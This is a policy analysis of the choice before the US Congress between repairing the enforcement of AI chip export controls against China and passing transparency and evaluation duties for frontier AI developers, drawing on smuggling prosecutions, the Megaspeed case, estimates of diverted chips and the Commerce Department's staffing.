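# Enforcing AI chip export controls or legislating AI transparency and evaluation: the choice before the US Congress

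## The two policies and the decision Congress faces

Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips to China to limit what China can build. Congress is also considering its first law requiring American developers of the most capable AI models to publish safety information and submit to outside testing. Two events in late 2026 brought the two issues together. Democrats, many of whom want to regulate AI developers, won both chambers of Congress in the November midterm elections. A month later the chief executive of Nvidia, the world's largest chipmaker, told a Senate committee that smugglers were getting its chips into China.

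### Why chips, and how a licence works

An AI model acquires its abilities in training, when thousands of chips running in parallel adjust billions of numbers inside it. Running the finished model for customers takes more of these chips, most of which are graphics processing units (GPUs). A government has some hope of controlling who gets the chips because they are physical goods made by a handful of firms, whereas know-how spreads through papers and departing employees.

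The US government has two main reasons for restricting chip exports to China, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). It wants to keep the American lead in chips and computing while slowing China's progress, especially in defence and intelligence. It also doubts that civilian buyers can be reliably separated from military ones, because Chinese policy deliberately turns commercial technology to military use. McGuire (2025), who worked on the controls at the White House and the State Department, told a House subcommittee that they are "one of the most powerful tools available to U.S. policymakers".

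Critics answer that the controls cost American firms sales and push China to make its own chips. The controls may have sped up China's chipmaking effort, but they did not start it, since Beijing adopted its plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, eight years before the first AI chip rule.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, is in charge of export controls. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which Congress passed as part of that year's defense bill. Under the Act, codified as *Export Control Reform* (2019), the Secretary of Commerce keeps a list of controlled items and a list of foreign parties who threaten national security or foreign policy. BIS's version of the second list is the Entity List, which names organisations abroad that may not receive controlled goods without a licence.

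An exporter whose product and destination fall under a control must apply to BIS for a licence before shipping. Other agencies take part in the decision. Congress set a nonbinding goal of deciding applications within about 30 days and prohibited fees for processing them. BIS can attach conditions to a licence and can later suspend or revoke it.

BIS also publishes a review policy for each class of goods and destination. Under a "presumption of denial", applicants should expect a refusal, although officials may still approve an unusual case. Under "case-by-case review", officials weigh each application on its merits. A licence requirement can therefore block almost all sales or allow billions of dollars' worth, depending on one paragraph of regulation that BIS can rewrite without first asking for public comment.

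The controls still apply to a chip after its first sale. Suppose an American firm lawfully sells a server to a data-centre company in Southeast Asia. If that company ships the server on to Shanghai, the Act treats the shipment as a re-export, and the company needs a licence even if no American is involved. If it instead passes the server to another user in the same country, that is an in-country transfer, which BIS can also control. Diversion means moving a controlled chip to a buyer or country that could not lawfully have received it.

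These definitions do not fit remote access well. The Act defines an export as a shipment or transmission, but a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in another country without importing anything. In September 2025, the Congressional Research Service still listed third-party computing as one of the parts of the supply chain open to China.

On paper, BIS has the powers to enforce these controls. The Act lets the Commerce Department demand information, monitor shipments, and inspect, detain or seize goods. Congress wrote in its statement of policy that enforcement needs "robust capabilities in monitoring, intelligence, and investigation". It also wrote that the government should use export controls only as far as necessary and only after weighing the cost to the economy, so both sides of the chip argument can quote the statement.

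### The chip rules from 2022 to early 2026

The rules have changed direction more than once, and the sequence matters for judging anyone's conduct.

- 7 October 2022: BIS required licences for advanced chips, for computers containing them and for the equipment to make them. The rule caught Nvidia's A100 and H100. Nvidia then designed the A800 and H800 for China, cutting the speed of the link between chips from 600 to 400 gigabytes a second to stay under the threshold.
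- October 2023: BIS closed that gap. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) brought in tests based on a chip's total processing performance and on its performance relative to its size. Nvidia answered with another chip for China, the H20.
- 15 January 2025: in its last week the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system meant to stop China getting computing power through third countries. It exempted 18 partner countries, capped the computing power going to most others, and kept the presumption of denial for China, Russia and North Korea.
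- 13 May 2025: the Trump administration announced that it was withdrawing the diffusion rule. Exporters would have had to comply with most of it two days later, by the date in Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a law firm's summary.
- Spring and summer 2025: BIS first required a licence for the H20, then approved sales to China on terms that gave the US government 15% of the proceeds. The Congressional Research Service pointed out that the Constitution bars taxes on exports and the 2018 Act bars licence fees.
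- 8 December 2025: President Trump said that he would allow sales of the more advanced H200 in return for a 25% fee, as a legal summary on JD Supra recounts.
- 15 January 2026: BIS moved the H200 and similar chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) attaches several conditions to that last change. The exporter must certify that American customers will face no delay and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half of the volume shipped to users in the United States. An independent American laboratory must confirm the chips' performance, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own remote users. The administration had accepted part of the critics' case by the time Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended the policy in a press release, saying that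 selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem".

The first H200s sold under the new rule did not reach China until August 2026, under import licences that Beijing granted case by case (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of that generation to China in the quarter to 25 October, then ended shipments without explaining why, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

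Anyone investigating a suspicious shipment therefore has to establish when it was shipped and by what route. Nvidia could sell an H20 to an ordinary Chinese customer without a licence in early 2025, but not that May. The January 2026 rule relaxed the policy only for exports from the United States to users in China and Macau, and left re-exports from other countries under the presumption of denial. Since then, a Chinese company has in principle been able to receive an H200 lawfully from the United States, but the same chip is still contraband if it arrives through a third country without a licence.

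### What a transparency or evaluation law would require

The other policy concerns frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models. Lawmakers define them by computing power, revenue or spending so that the duties apply to a few large firms and not to start-ups.

A transparency duty requires such a company to disclose information about its models and safety practices. It might have to publish a safety framework, which sets out the severe risks it tests for and what it will do if a model shows them. It might also have to release a model report with each new model, describing the model's abilities, tests and safeguards, and send the government an incident report when a model causes serious harm or nearly does. An evaluation duty also requires the company to let outsiders test the model or audit its safety practices, because a company that reports on itself chooses what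 to measure and how to describe the result.

Transparency and evaluation duties, in their plain form, don't require a developer to get permission. The developer may release its model whatever the documents contain, and the law relies on regulators, courts, customers and journalists to act on what they learn. Under licensing, the company must wait for approval before it releases or even trains a model. The chip controls also require approval in advance. A ban or a pause prevents the company from going ahead at all. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for pausing advanced AI and banning superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. Representative George Whitesides, a founder of that caucus, calls the choice between a ban and doing nothing a false one, and transparency and evaluation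 duties fall between the two.

The line between a disclosure law and a licensing law can blur. Representative Lori Trahan of Massachusetts plans a bill under which independent experts would evaluate leading models against safety standards. Such a law would still be a disclosure law if a failing result only went into a public report, but it would in effect require a licence if a regulator could hold the model back until it passed.

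As of early December 2026, no federal statute imposes either duty on frontier developers. AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) reports that Republican majorities in the outgoing Congress declined to pass restrictions on AI and that President Trump has repeatedly dismissed calls for mandatory rules. In December, Newsweek reported that the relevant bills were still in committee and quoted Nuala O'Connor, a technology-governance specialist, as saying that required testing and reporting might "possibly" come. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, does test models, but mostly by voluntary agreement.

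### Legislating and investigating

Congress has two tools here, and they need very different amounts of agreement.

For a bill to become law, the House and Senate must pass the same text and the president must normally sign it. If he vetoes it, two-thirds of each chamber can override the veto, which in practice means winning over many members of his own party. Sponsors can improve their odds by attaching a measure to a bill that has to pass every year. The Export Control Reform Act became law that way.

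A single committee with subpoena power can compel witnesses and documents without the other chamber or the president. The Senate Banking Committee has authorised a subpoena for Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, in case he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, as Mollman and Feldman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang hearing*. House lawmakers had already questioned Nvidia's chief executive behind closed doors for more than 11 hours. A committee can find out what happened, embarrass people into acting, and help prepare a law or prosecution that others must carry out, but it cannot itself change an export rule, seize a chip or convict a smuggler.

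Congress can use legislation or investigation to pursue either policy. It can legislate on chips through the Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act, which would add export controls and have bipartisan support, according to Associated Press' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). It can also investigate AI developers. In October 2026 Democratic leaders on House committees asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and SpaceX to describe their security practices and to report cases of AI tools acting in ways their designers did not intend. They made this request as members of the minority, but from January they can expect to hold committee majorities and the power to issue subpoenas.

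### Washington in December 2026

US officials are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based Nvidia customer, helped divert chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. On 3 December 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met members of the Senate Banking Committee to discuss export controls.

The testimony matters more for policy than the affair. Nvidia had long maintained that nobody was diverting its most advanced chips to China, but Huang told the committee that he "regretfully" believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had complied with the law and had no proof against Megaspeed.

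Nvidia's admission, made against its own interest after years of denial, is good evidence that smuggling happens, though the company gave no number of chips and named no culprit. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted to know why the government had let Nvidia put national security at risk (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). That question concerns the Commerce Department as much as Nvidia.

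The new Congress convenes on 3 January 2027. Democrats plan bills on independent testing, companies' liability for harm and the electricity costs of data centres. McQue (2026), in *Regulating AI will being a top priority for congressional Democrats*, expects stiff opposition from the administration. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the financial firm Raymond James, nonetheless thinks the chance of legislation is "much higher than people anticipate", partly because a crisis could build enough support to overcome the president. In a Quinnipiac poll, 91% of respondents wanted safety guardrails for AI systems. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman, doubts that any of this will matter, because technology companies fund the politicians who would regulate them.

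Chip measures start with more Republican support, although that does not guarantee a signature from a president who approved the H200 sales himself.

### Three questions in one

The choice is whether, in the months after 3 January 2027, Congress should first work on finding out how the chip controls failed and repairing them, or on passing a law that requires frontier developers to publish safety information and accept independent evaluation. People who argue about this choice are often answering different questions.

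The fair way to compare the two policies is by what each would add to current practice. Chip controls already exist, so Congress would be adding better enforcement. The value of that depends on how many chips evade the controls now and how many of those better enforcement would stop. The value of a transparency law likewise depends on what it would add to what developers already publish and what evaluators already see by agreement.

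Others ask which policy Congress should take up first, and the answer does not depend only on which matters more. A committee might sensibly start with the less important one if documents could disappear or if a bill that could include it is about to advance. It might also start early on the more important one because drafting will take a year.

The two policies may not compete. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, treats them as parts of one plan. He argues that democracies can accept slower AI development from strong regulation only if chip controls and other measures slow China enough. He has an interest in both policies, because his company would fall under the regulation and competes with Chinese developers, but the argument can be judged on its merits. The policies could still compete for time and staff, since committees have limited staff and hearing days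 and the Senate has limited floor time. A president who dislikes mandatory AI rules may also sign only a limited number of them. The Commerce Department, which houses both BIS and CAISI, might have to carry out both policies at once.

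## Establishing how controlled chips reach China, and how many

Chinese companies have obtained American computing power partly through smuggling and partly through arrangements that were legal at the time. Prosecutors can pursue smugglers, but stopping the legal arrangements requires changing the rules. Combining the two therefore overstates how much a tougher enforcement agency would help, though counting only smuggling omits what may be the larger source.

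### Which routes broke the law

The crudest method is to lie about the buyer. In Operation Gatekeeper, a case the US Department of Justice announced in December 2025, prosecutors allege that straw purchasers obtained Nvidia GPUs by pretending to buy for American customers or customers in countries where the sale needed no licence. They also allege that workers at several American warehouses replaced the Nvidia labels with those of a fake company, SANDKYAN, and that the export paperwork described the goods as generic computer parts.

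Smugglers often send the goods through a third country first, a practice called transshipment. In June 2026 Malaysian customs officers at Kuala Lumpur airport seized 72 servers that the shipper had declared as "computer components" and planned to send on to another destination in Asia (The Straits Times, *Malaysian Customs seizes AI chips worth $16.7m at Kuala Lumpur airport*, 2026). In October Malaysia intercepted a second shipment, worth $12.2 million and labelled as electric components (Fortune, *Malaysia intercepted $12.2 million shipment of servers with AI chips*, 2026). C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that works from trade and corporate records, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia GPUs through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China between 2023 and 2025. They were worth only about $13.4 million in total, but they included only shipments whose paperwork openly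 mentioned the chips.

A shell company outside China is harder to classify. Since October 2023 the controls have covered sales to any company headquartered in China, wherever it takes delivery. If a firm is registered in Singapore but run from China, selling it restricted chips without a licence is unlawful even if the chips never leave Singapore. A seller who checks only the company register sees a Singaporean customer, and until November 2026 sales to such a customer needed no licence. Whether the sale was a crime depends on who controlled the buyer and what the seller knew.

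Chinese companies' American affiliates could buy controlled chips legally, because a sale inside the United States is not an export and needs no licence. The best-known example is Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker affiliated with Inspur, which is a Chinese server maker on the Entity List. Chinese-owned firms in the United States have obtained advanced chips and then leased or sold them to companies in Southeast Asia, according to a CBS News investigation summarised in Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026).

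Remote access, which requires no chip smuggling, was mostly legal too. According to a Wall Street Journal story retold by Fortune (2025), Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia in March 2025 with hard drives full of data, planning to build AI models on Nvidia chips in Malaysian data centres and take the models home. A BIS rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for data centres that offer Chinese companies substantial capacity.

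One chip can travel several of these routes. Under the rules in force in 2025, a Chinese affiliate could legally buy it in California and ship it to a Malaysian data centre, and a company in Hangzhou could legally rent it there. It would be a crime if the data centre's owner were a Chinese front, or if someone later flew the chip to Shanghai.

### Megaspeed

Investigators suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of both. C4ADS, citing Bloomberg and the New York Times, describes it as the largest importer of Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asia, with $4.6 billion of imports up to 2025. Megaspeed once belonged to a holding entity owned by Alice Huang, a Chinese citizen. She is not related to Jensen Huang, but her relationship with him led to his brief resignation in November 2026.

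Megaspeed's early history looks suspicious. In November 2023, three weeks after BIS extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies everywhere, Alice Huang's holding entity transferred Megaspeed to a newly incorporated Singapore entity. Four days later Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider. McGuire (2026), in *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, adds that it then had no customers and no experience of running a data centre. It ended the year with $5.7 million in cash and $33 million in assets. Yet it won a commitment from the Chinese company Alibaba, raised billions of dollars and spent the money on chips, which suppliers shipped without a licence because Megaspeed was nominally Singaporean.

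A supplier who knew those dates had good reason to ask who really owned the business, but these facts don't prove a crime. Start-ups borrow against a big customer's promise, and owners restructure companies to comply with a new rule as well as to evade it.

Reuters reviewed 110 of Megaspeed's internal contract approvals from 2024 and 2025, which list $13.3 billion in contracts for controlled Nvidia hardware, according to AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026), whose headline gives the sum in Singapore dollars. The largest entries involve Apex Enterprise Solutions, an Alibaba subsidiary in Singapore. They include a refundable deposit of $2.12 billion for 615 computing systems and a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems with Blackwell chips, then Nvidia's newest generation. Both amended an existing agreement to supply computing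 power. The approvals do not identify the final users or record any hardware reaching China, so the $13.3 billion, the largest figure in the Megaspeed case, is mainly evidence that computing power was rented.

The renting may still have violated rules introduced in 2023 to curb shipments of restricted chips that someone else acquires on a Chinese firm's behalf, because Alibaba also had a financial tie to Megaspeed. *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny* (Cheong and Liang, 2026) describes a June 2024 agreement in which Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary pledged equipment to Apex as security for its obligations. The pledge was still active in November 2026. Secured deals are common in business, so the pledge confirms little more than a financial tie. Culper Research, a short-seller that stood to profit if Nvidia's shares fell, alleged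 that Alibaba may have sent billions through Apex to pay for Megaspeed's chips.

Alibaba says that Apex never diverted chips in violation of US restrictions. It also called a New York Times account of Megaspeed running Nvidia chips for Alibaba "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

The official investigation is better documented. According to a statement by the Justice and Commerce departments, summarised in EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026), Commerce opened its investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025. That June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents made an on-site check in Singapore with local law enforcement. The Justice Department then took the lead in a criminal investigation. In the statement, the departments did not allege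 wrongdoing by Nvidia.

Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after the listing, and McGuire suggests that Aivres, previously one of its main suppliers, may have been among them. *Megaspeed records hit $13.3bn as Nvidia says its ‘policy is to comply’* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the records Reuters saw include an $804 million order for Nvidia's GB300 systems from an Inspur-linked supplier. Nvidia now says it is finishing its due diligence on Aivres and does not plan to sell to it.

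Until December 2026, the public case that chips actually went to China rested mostly on comparing Megaspeed's imports with Nvidia's count of the chips at Megaspeed's sites. By November 2025 Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, and Nvidia had catalogued the equivalent of about 86,000. *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing power, treats the difference of 50,000 as the number possibly diverted. Some of these chips could have been in storage, in transit or at a site that nobody visited, so Epoch AI's model allows the number diverted through Megaspeed to be as low as zero.

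Megaspeed denies the allegations. In a statement of 23 December 2025, which China Money Network's *Megaspeed Denies Nvidia Chip Smuggling Claims Tied to China Scrutiny* (2026) reproduces in part, it said that BIS, Malaysia's trade ministry and Nvidia had inspected it over six months and found "no evidence" of illicit transfers. Nvidia said in November 2026 that it had investigated and "debunked" the diversion claims the year before. These denials are hard to reconcile with the official account. Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed by mid-2025, and the BIS site check led to a criminal inquiry. Jensen Huang also partly retreated from Nvidia's denial. By McGuire's account, he testified in the Senate that he had probably become aware around 2025 that smugglers might be getting some Nvidia chips into China.

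The US government blacklisted both Megaspeed and Apex on 23 November 2026, citing the possible diversion of advanced computing equipment. On 8 December, a new federal indictment alleged a conspiracy involving Megaspeed to divert Nvidia chips to China, and added as a defendant the owner of a company that makes components for Chinese missile and radar systems (Viviani, 2026, *Chinese missile parts supplier, Megaspeed linked in $2.5B Nvidia server smuggling case*). These are still allegations, and no court has found that Megaspeed sent a chip to China.

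### What prosecutors have charged and proved

That indictment expanded the largest chip case so far. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people linked to the server maker Super Micro Computer, or Supermicro: its co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and a contractor, Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun. Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives of a Southeast Asian firm, called only "Company-1" in the charges, to order servers that could not legally go to China without a licence (eWeek, *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*). A network of brokers then allegedly moved most of them to China. The government also accuses the group of staging dummy servers to mislead inspectors (Justice Department release, reposted by MCAC as *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*).

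People often confuse two sums in the charges. Prosecutors say Company-1 bought at least $2.5 billion worth of servers from about 2024 onwards. They give a specific figure for diversion only for late April to mid-May 2025, when more than $510 million worth allegedly went to China (*How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026)).

Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026 to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to smuggle goods, according to China Economic Review's *Contractor pleads guilty to diverting Nvidia chips from US to China* (2026). His plea is good evidence that a conspiracy existed, but it does not prove the $2.5 billion figure or settle the case against Liaw, who has denied the charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*.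 Chang was a fugitive when the case became public. *Suspects conspired to divert Nvidia products to China, US Justice Department claims* (Combs, 2026) identifies Shuwei Shao as another person in the December indictment and reports that Nvidia is cooperating with law enforcement.

The other prosecutions are smaller:

- Greg Lui, the owner of a Californian technology company, October 2026. Agents arrested him on charges of smuggling more than $300 million worth of servers to China with false paperwork and shipments through third countries. An FBI official said that he had allegedly sold to the Chinese government, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).
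- Operation Gatekeeper, December 2025. One company in the case, Hao Global, pleaded guilty. Epoch AI takes from its plea deal a figure of 1,776 H100 chips believed to have reached China. The relabelling allegations concern a separate defendant, Gong, who owned a New York technology company.
- The Tampa case, November 2025. The US Department of Justice (2025) announced the arrest of four people in Florida, Alabama and California, accusing them of faking contracts and paperwork to send Nvidia GPUs to China through other countries. Epoch AI, which lists the case under the name of a front company, Janford Realtor, counts 400 A100s.
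- ALX Solutions, a Californian firm, 2025. Epoch AI's tally attributes about 1,600 H100s to it.

EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) finds much the same methods across the prosecutions: legitimate-looking companies, Southeast Asian transit points and relabelled goods. The quantities range from a few hundred chips to tens of thousands. In Epoch AI's April 2026 tally, the only quantity that rests on a plea deal is Hao Global's 1,776, less than 0.3% of Epoch's central estimate of the total. All the large numbers in this debate are therefore allegations or estimates. The small figure is weak evidence of the true scale, because criminal courts work slowly and prosecutors need to prove only enough to convict.

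### Estimates of the total

The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published the earliest of the main estimates in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). In spring 2026, the China newsletter ChinaTalk published *How Much Compute Does China Have?* and Epoch AI published *Diversion and resale*. Epoch AI added a check against customs data that September in Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*.

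Most of these figures are in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100s that would match the chips' total peak calculating speed. One B200, a Blackwell chip, counts as about 2.5.

| Source | What it measures | Central figure | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | Chips smuggled in 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| ChinaTalk | Computing power smuggled, mostly in 2024 and 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
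| Epoch AI | Computing power smuggled through 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |
| Juniewicz | Unexplained server trade from Malaysia, 2024–25 | $3.2 billion | – |
| ChinaTalk | Computing power rented abroad | 1,026,000 H100-equivalents | 600,000 to 1.8 million |

CNAS and ChinaTalk both used Monte Carlo simulation. In this method, an analyst gives each unknown, such as the number of front companies, a range of plausible values. A computer then draws from those ranges many thousands of times, and the analyst reports the spread of the results. CNAS modelled two smuggling pathways. In one, shell companies buy modest numbers of chips from resellers and re-export them. In the other, smugglers set up real cloud companies as fronts, buy chips in bulk and divert some of them.

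CNAS's weakest step is extrapolating from known cases. Most of the evidence came from six news outlets, whose reporters had interviewed Chinese sellers of contraband chips. These sellers may well exaggerate their stock. As a check, CNAS searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings, which implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s. It called those data patchy and probably unreliable.

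ChinaTalk's smuggling estimate is largely based on CNAS's. Its analyst, Aqib Zakaria, took CNAS's figure of 140,000 chips for 2024, treated each chip as roughly one H100, and added his own simulated estimate of 312,000 H100-equivalents for 2025. His model's estimate for 2025 was 240,000 before the Supermicro charges became public. That single indictment raised it by 30%, so another big case could change it by as much.

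Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. First, it listed every public allegation of diverted or missing chips, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents, discounted them for error, and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling. This gave a median of about 530,000. Second, it multiplied the likely number of grey-market vendors in China by the number of chips each might sell in a year, which gave a median of about 700,000. Blending the two estimates gave 660,000, or roughly a third of China's total computing power.

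The export-side estimate depends on the share of smuggling that is detected. Epoch AI assumed about 25%, with a range from 10% to 80% (60% in one of its footnotes), partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Without any discount for false allegations, 282,000 chips would become about 350,000 at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%. The vendor-side estimate is also uncertain, because one vendor might sell 200 chips a year or 12,000.

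The list of allegations may count some chips twice. The Supermicro and Megaspeed cases make up about nine-tenths of the tally, and Epoch AI added them together because they appeared to be separate in April. The December indictment connects them. If the chips missing from Megaspeed were the same ones prosecutors count in the Supermicro case, the tally would fall to about 171,000. The overlap may be small, since earlier reporting pointed to different suppliers. Still, Epoch AI's statement that the true total is "almost certain" to exceed 300,000 seems less well supported than it did in the spring.

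The lower end of its final range, 290,000, also calls for some caution, because the export-side estimate alone went down to 180,000 and the Chinese-side estimate to 230,000. Averaging two uncertain estimates narrows the range, which is reasonable if their errors are independent. These errors may not be, since both estimates may include some of the same chips and both draw on the same newspapers.

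The customs comparison is the most useful check because it relies on different evidence. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. A smuggler has to deceive Malaysian customs but has less reason to deceive China's, since selling the chips inside China is legal. The comparison's weak point is its assumption that the missing $3.2 billion consisted of restricted AI servers. Customs figures from two countries often differ for ordinary reasons, such as one recording where goods were made and the other where they were going. The gap also covers only one route. It is consistent with smuggling worth billions of dollars, but it does not help much in choosing between estimates of 300,000 and a million chips.

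The three estimates of several hundred thousand chips only partly corroborate one another, because ChinaTalk started from CNAS's figure and Epoch AI borrowed CNAS's vendor method. Any mistake in that method would affect all three. The order of magnitude still holds, because the indictments, the open grey market and the customs gap together are very hard to reconcile with smuggling of only a few thousand chips, the scale that the convictions alone might suggest.

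ChinaTalk's estimate for remote access is larger than any of the central estimates for smuggling, but less reliable. Zakaria added up known and rumoured data-centre projects, many of them in Southeast Asia, then applied a multiplier that is close to a guess to account for projects nobody has found. If the estimate is even roughly right, remote access was the biggest source of controlled computing power for Chinese companies up to 2025, and BIS agents mostly had no authority to stop it.

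### The records that would give a count

On 3 December 2026, senators asked Huang for the number of chips that had gone to Megaspeed, but he did not give one. McGuire, who thought the most important purpose of the hearings was to establish the total, called Huang's answers "evasive and noncommittal". Huang said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for the companies his customers resold them to.

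The second point is partly fair. Nvidia sells many of its chips to server makers, which sell to cloud companies, which may sell or lease to others, and no single firm has records of the whole chain. But Nvidia took inventory at Megaspeed's sites, so it knows more than its sales records alone would show.

Investigators could count the chips by matching records held by different parties. Nvidia and server makers such as Supermicro and Aivres have the serial numbers of what they shipped and the names of the buyers. Nvidia's site inventory and the BIS inspection report from June 2025 should list what was on site. Comparing these records would show which of the 50,000 Megaspeed chips are missing, and import and resale papers could explain some of the gap. McGuire wants investigators to do this with Nvidia and all of its customers, data centre by data centre.

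Share registers, loan agreements and bank records would show whether Megaspeed was Chinese-controlled when it bought the chips. Usage logs and customer contracts would show who rented them, which the Reuters documents do not establish. Zakaria asked all four major American cloud providers what share of their computing power serves Chinese companies, and none would tell him. BIS's licensing files would help separate lawful shipments from unlawful ones. McGuire proposes that Commerce send those files to Congress every quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Chip Smuggling Suspicions Spur Call for Tighter US Export Controls* (2026).

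Some of the evidence is in China and can be inspected. One loan filing shows that a borrower put up a Blackwell rack in Shanghai as security for $14 million, and another record lists a second Blackwell system at the same site. The Taiwanese manufacturer Gigabyte says it shipped racks to Malaysia under an export licence (EconoTimes' *Gigabyte Says Blackwell Racks Were Shipped to Malaysia Under an Export License* (2026)). A serial number from the Shanghai site would show whether the racks there are the ones Gigabyte shipped and, if so, who had them last.

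Even complete company records would miss some chips, particularly those that small brokers bought one or two at a time and carried out under false labels. But the records could help test the assumption on which the estimates depend most, the amount of smuggling that goes unnoticed, which is currently a guess by analogy with tax evasion. Investigators could measure it by checking serial numbers at a random sample of Southeast Asian data centres, including ones that nobody suspects, and counting the missing chips.

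## Locating the failure in agencies and companies

Controlled chips can reach China because the rules allow the transaction, because BIS has too few people to notice it, because officials know about it and decline to act, or because a seller ignores the warning signs. Congress needs to know which, since the remedies differ. Hiring more agents would not stop a lawful rental, for example, and a stricter rule would not help if officials don't enforce it.

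| Cause | What the records would show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Gap in the rules | The sale or rental needed no licence when it took place | Rewrite the rule |
| Too few people, too little money | Tips that nobody opened and late inspections, across all kinds of goods | Hire and fund |
| Officials' decision not to act | Agents had evidence and time, and a superior refused or delayed the next step | Oversight, new leadership, or duties that officials cannot waive |
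| Poor compliance by sellers | The seller had facts pointing to diversion and shipped anyway | Penalties and stricter checks on customers |

The causes overlap, so it helps to follow one shipment at a time. For a server that left Malaysia for Shanghai in 2025, the rules failed if no step of its journey required a licence. If a step did require one, the next question is whether anyone at BIS had a tip, a shipping record or an inspection report about the buyer. If nobody did, BIS may have been short of staff or looking in the wrong place. If somebody did, the case file should show who decided what to do about it. The seller's files need reading in every case, because the seller's legal duties apply even when the government is inattentive.

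Chinese companies obtained much of what they did through gaps in the rules, notably by using remote access and American affiliates. But leaving a gap open is also a decision once officials know about it.

### Money and people

BIS had a budget of $235 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended in September, according to Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027*. The administration had requested $303 million, and Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, defended that request before a House subcommittee in June 2025, as Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025) reported. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025) assigned $239 million to defence-related work alone, which is more than the bureau's entire budget that year.

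Between fiscal years 2013 and 2024, BIS's funding roughly doubled, rising by $97 million, and its funded positions rose from 403 to 585, according to *Commerce Should Improve Workforce Planning and Information Sharing* (2025) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. Its workload grew too, yet BIS had done no long-term workforce planning since 2016, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). In mid-2025, then, BIS could say that it was stretched but had no up-to-date plan showing how many people it needed, or where.

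For fiscal year 2027, BIS has asked for $450 million and 1,077 positions, including 290 more enforcement agents (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027*). The 1,077 positions are more likely the new total, although Mondaq's summary treats them all as additional. Both summaries itemise increases totalling only 425, which, added to the 585 positions of 2024, gives about 1,010.

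Funded positions also overstate the workforce if people have left and BIS has not replaced them. An investigator should ask how many agents were working each month, how many positions were vacant, and when and why people left. Those figures, unlike a budget total, would show whether BIS lost experienced chip investigators during 2025.

The scarcest staff are the export control officers, whom BIS posts abroad to check on foreign buyers. Kessler told the subcommittee there were 12 worldwide. By the time of the 2027 request there were 25, according to Mondaq's *More Guards, No Guides*.

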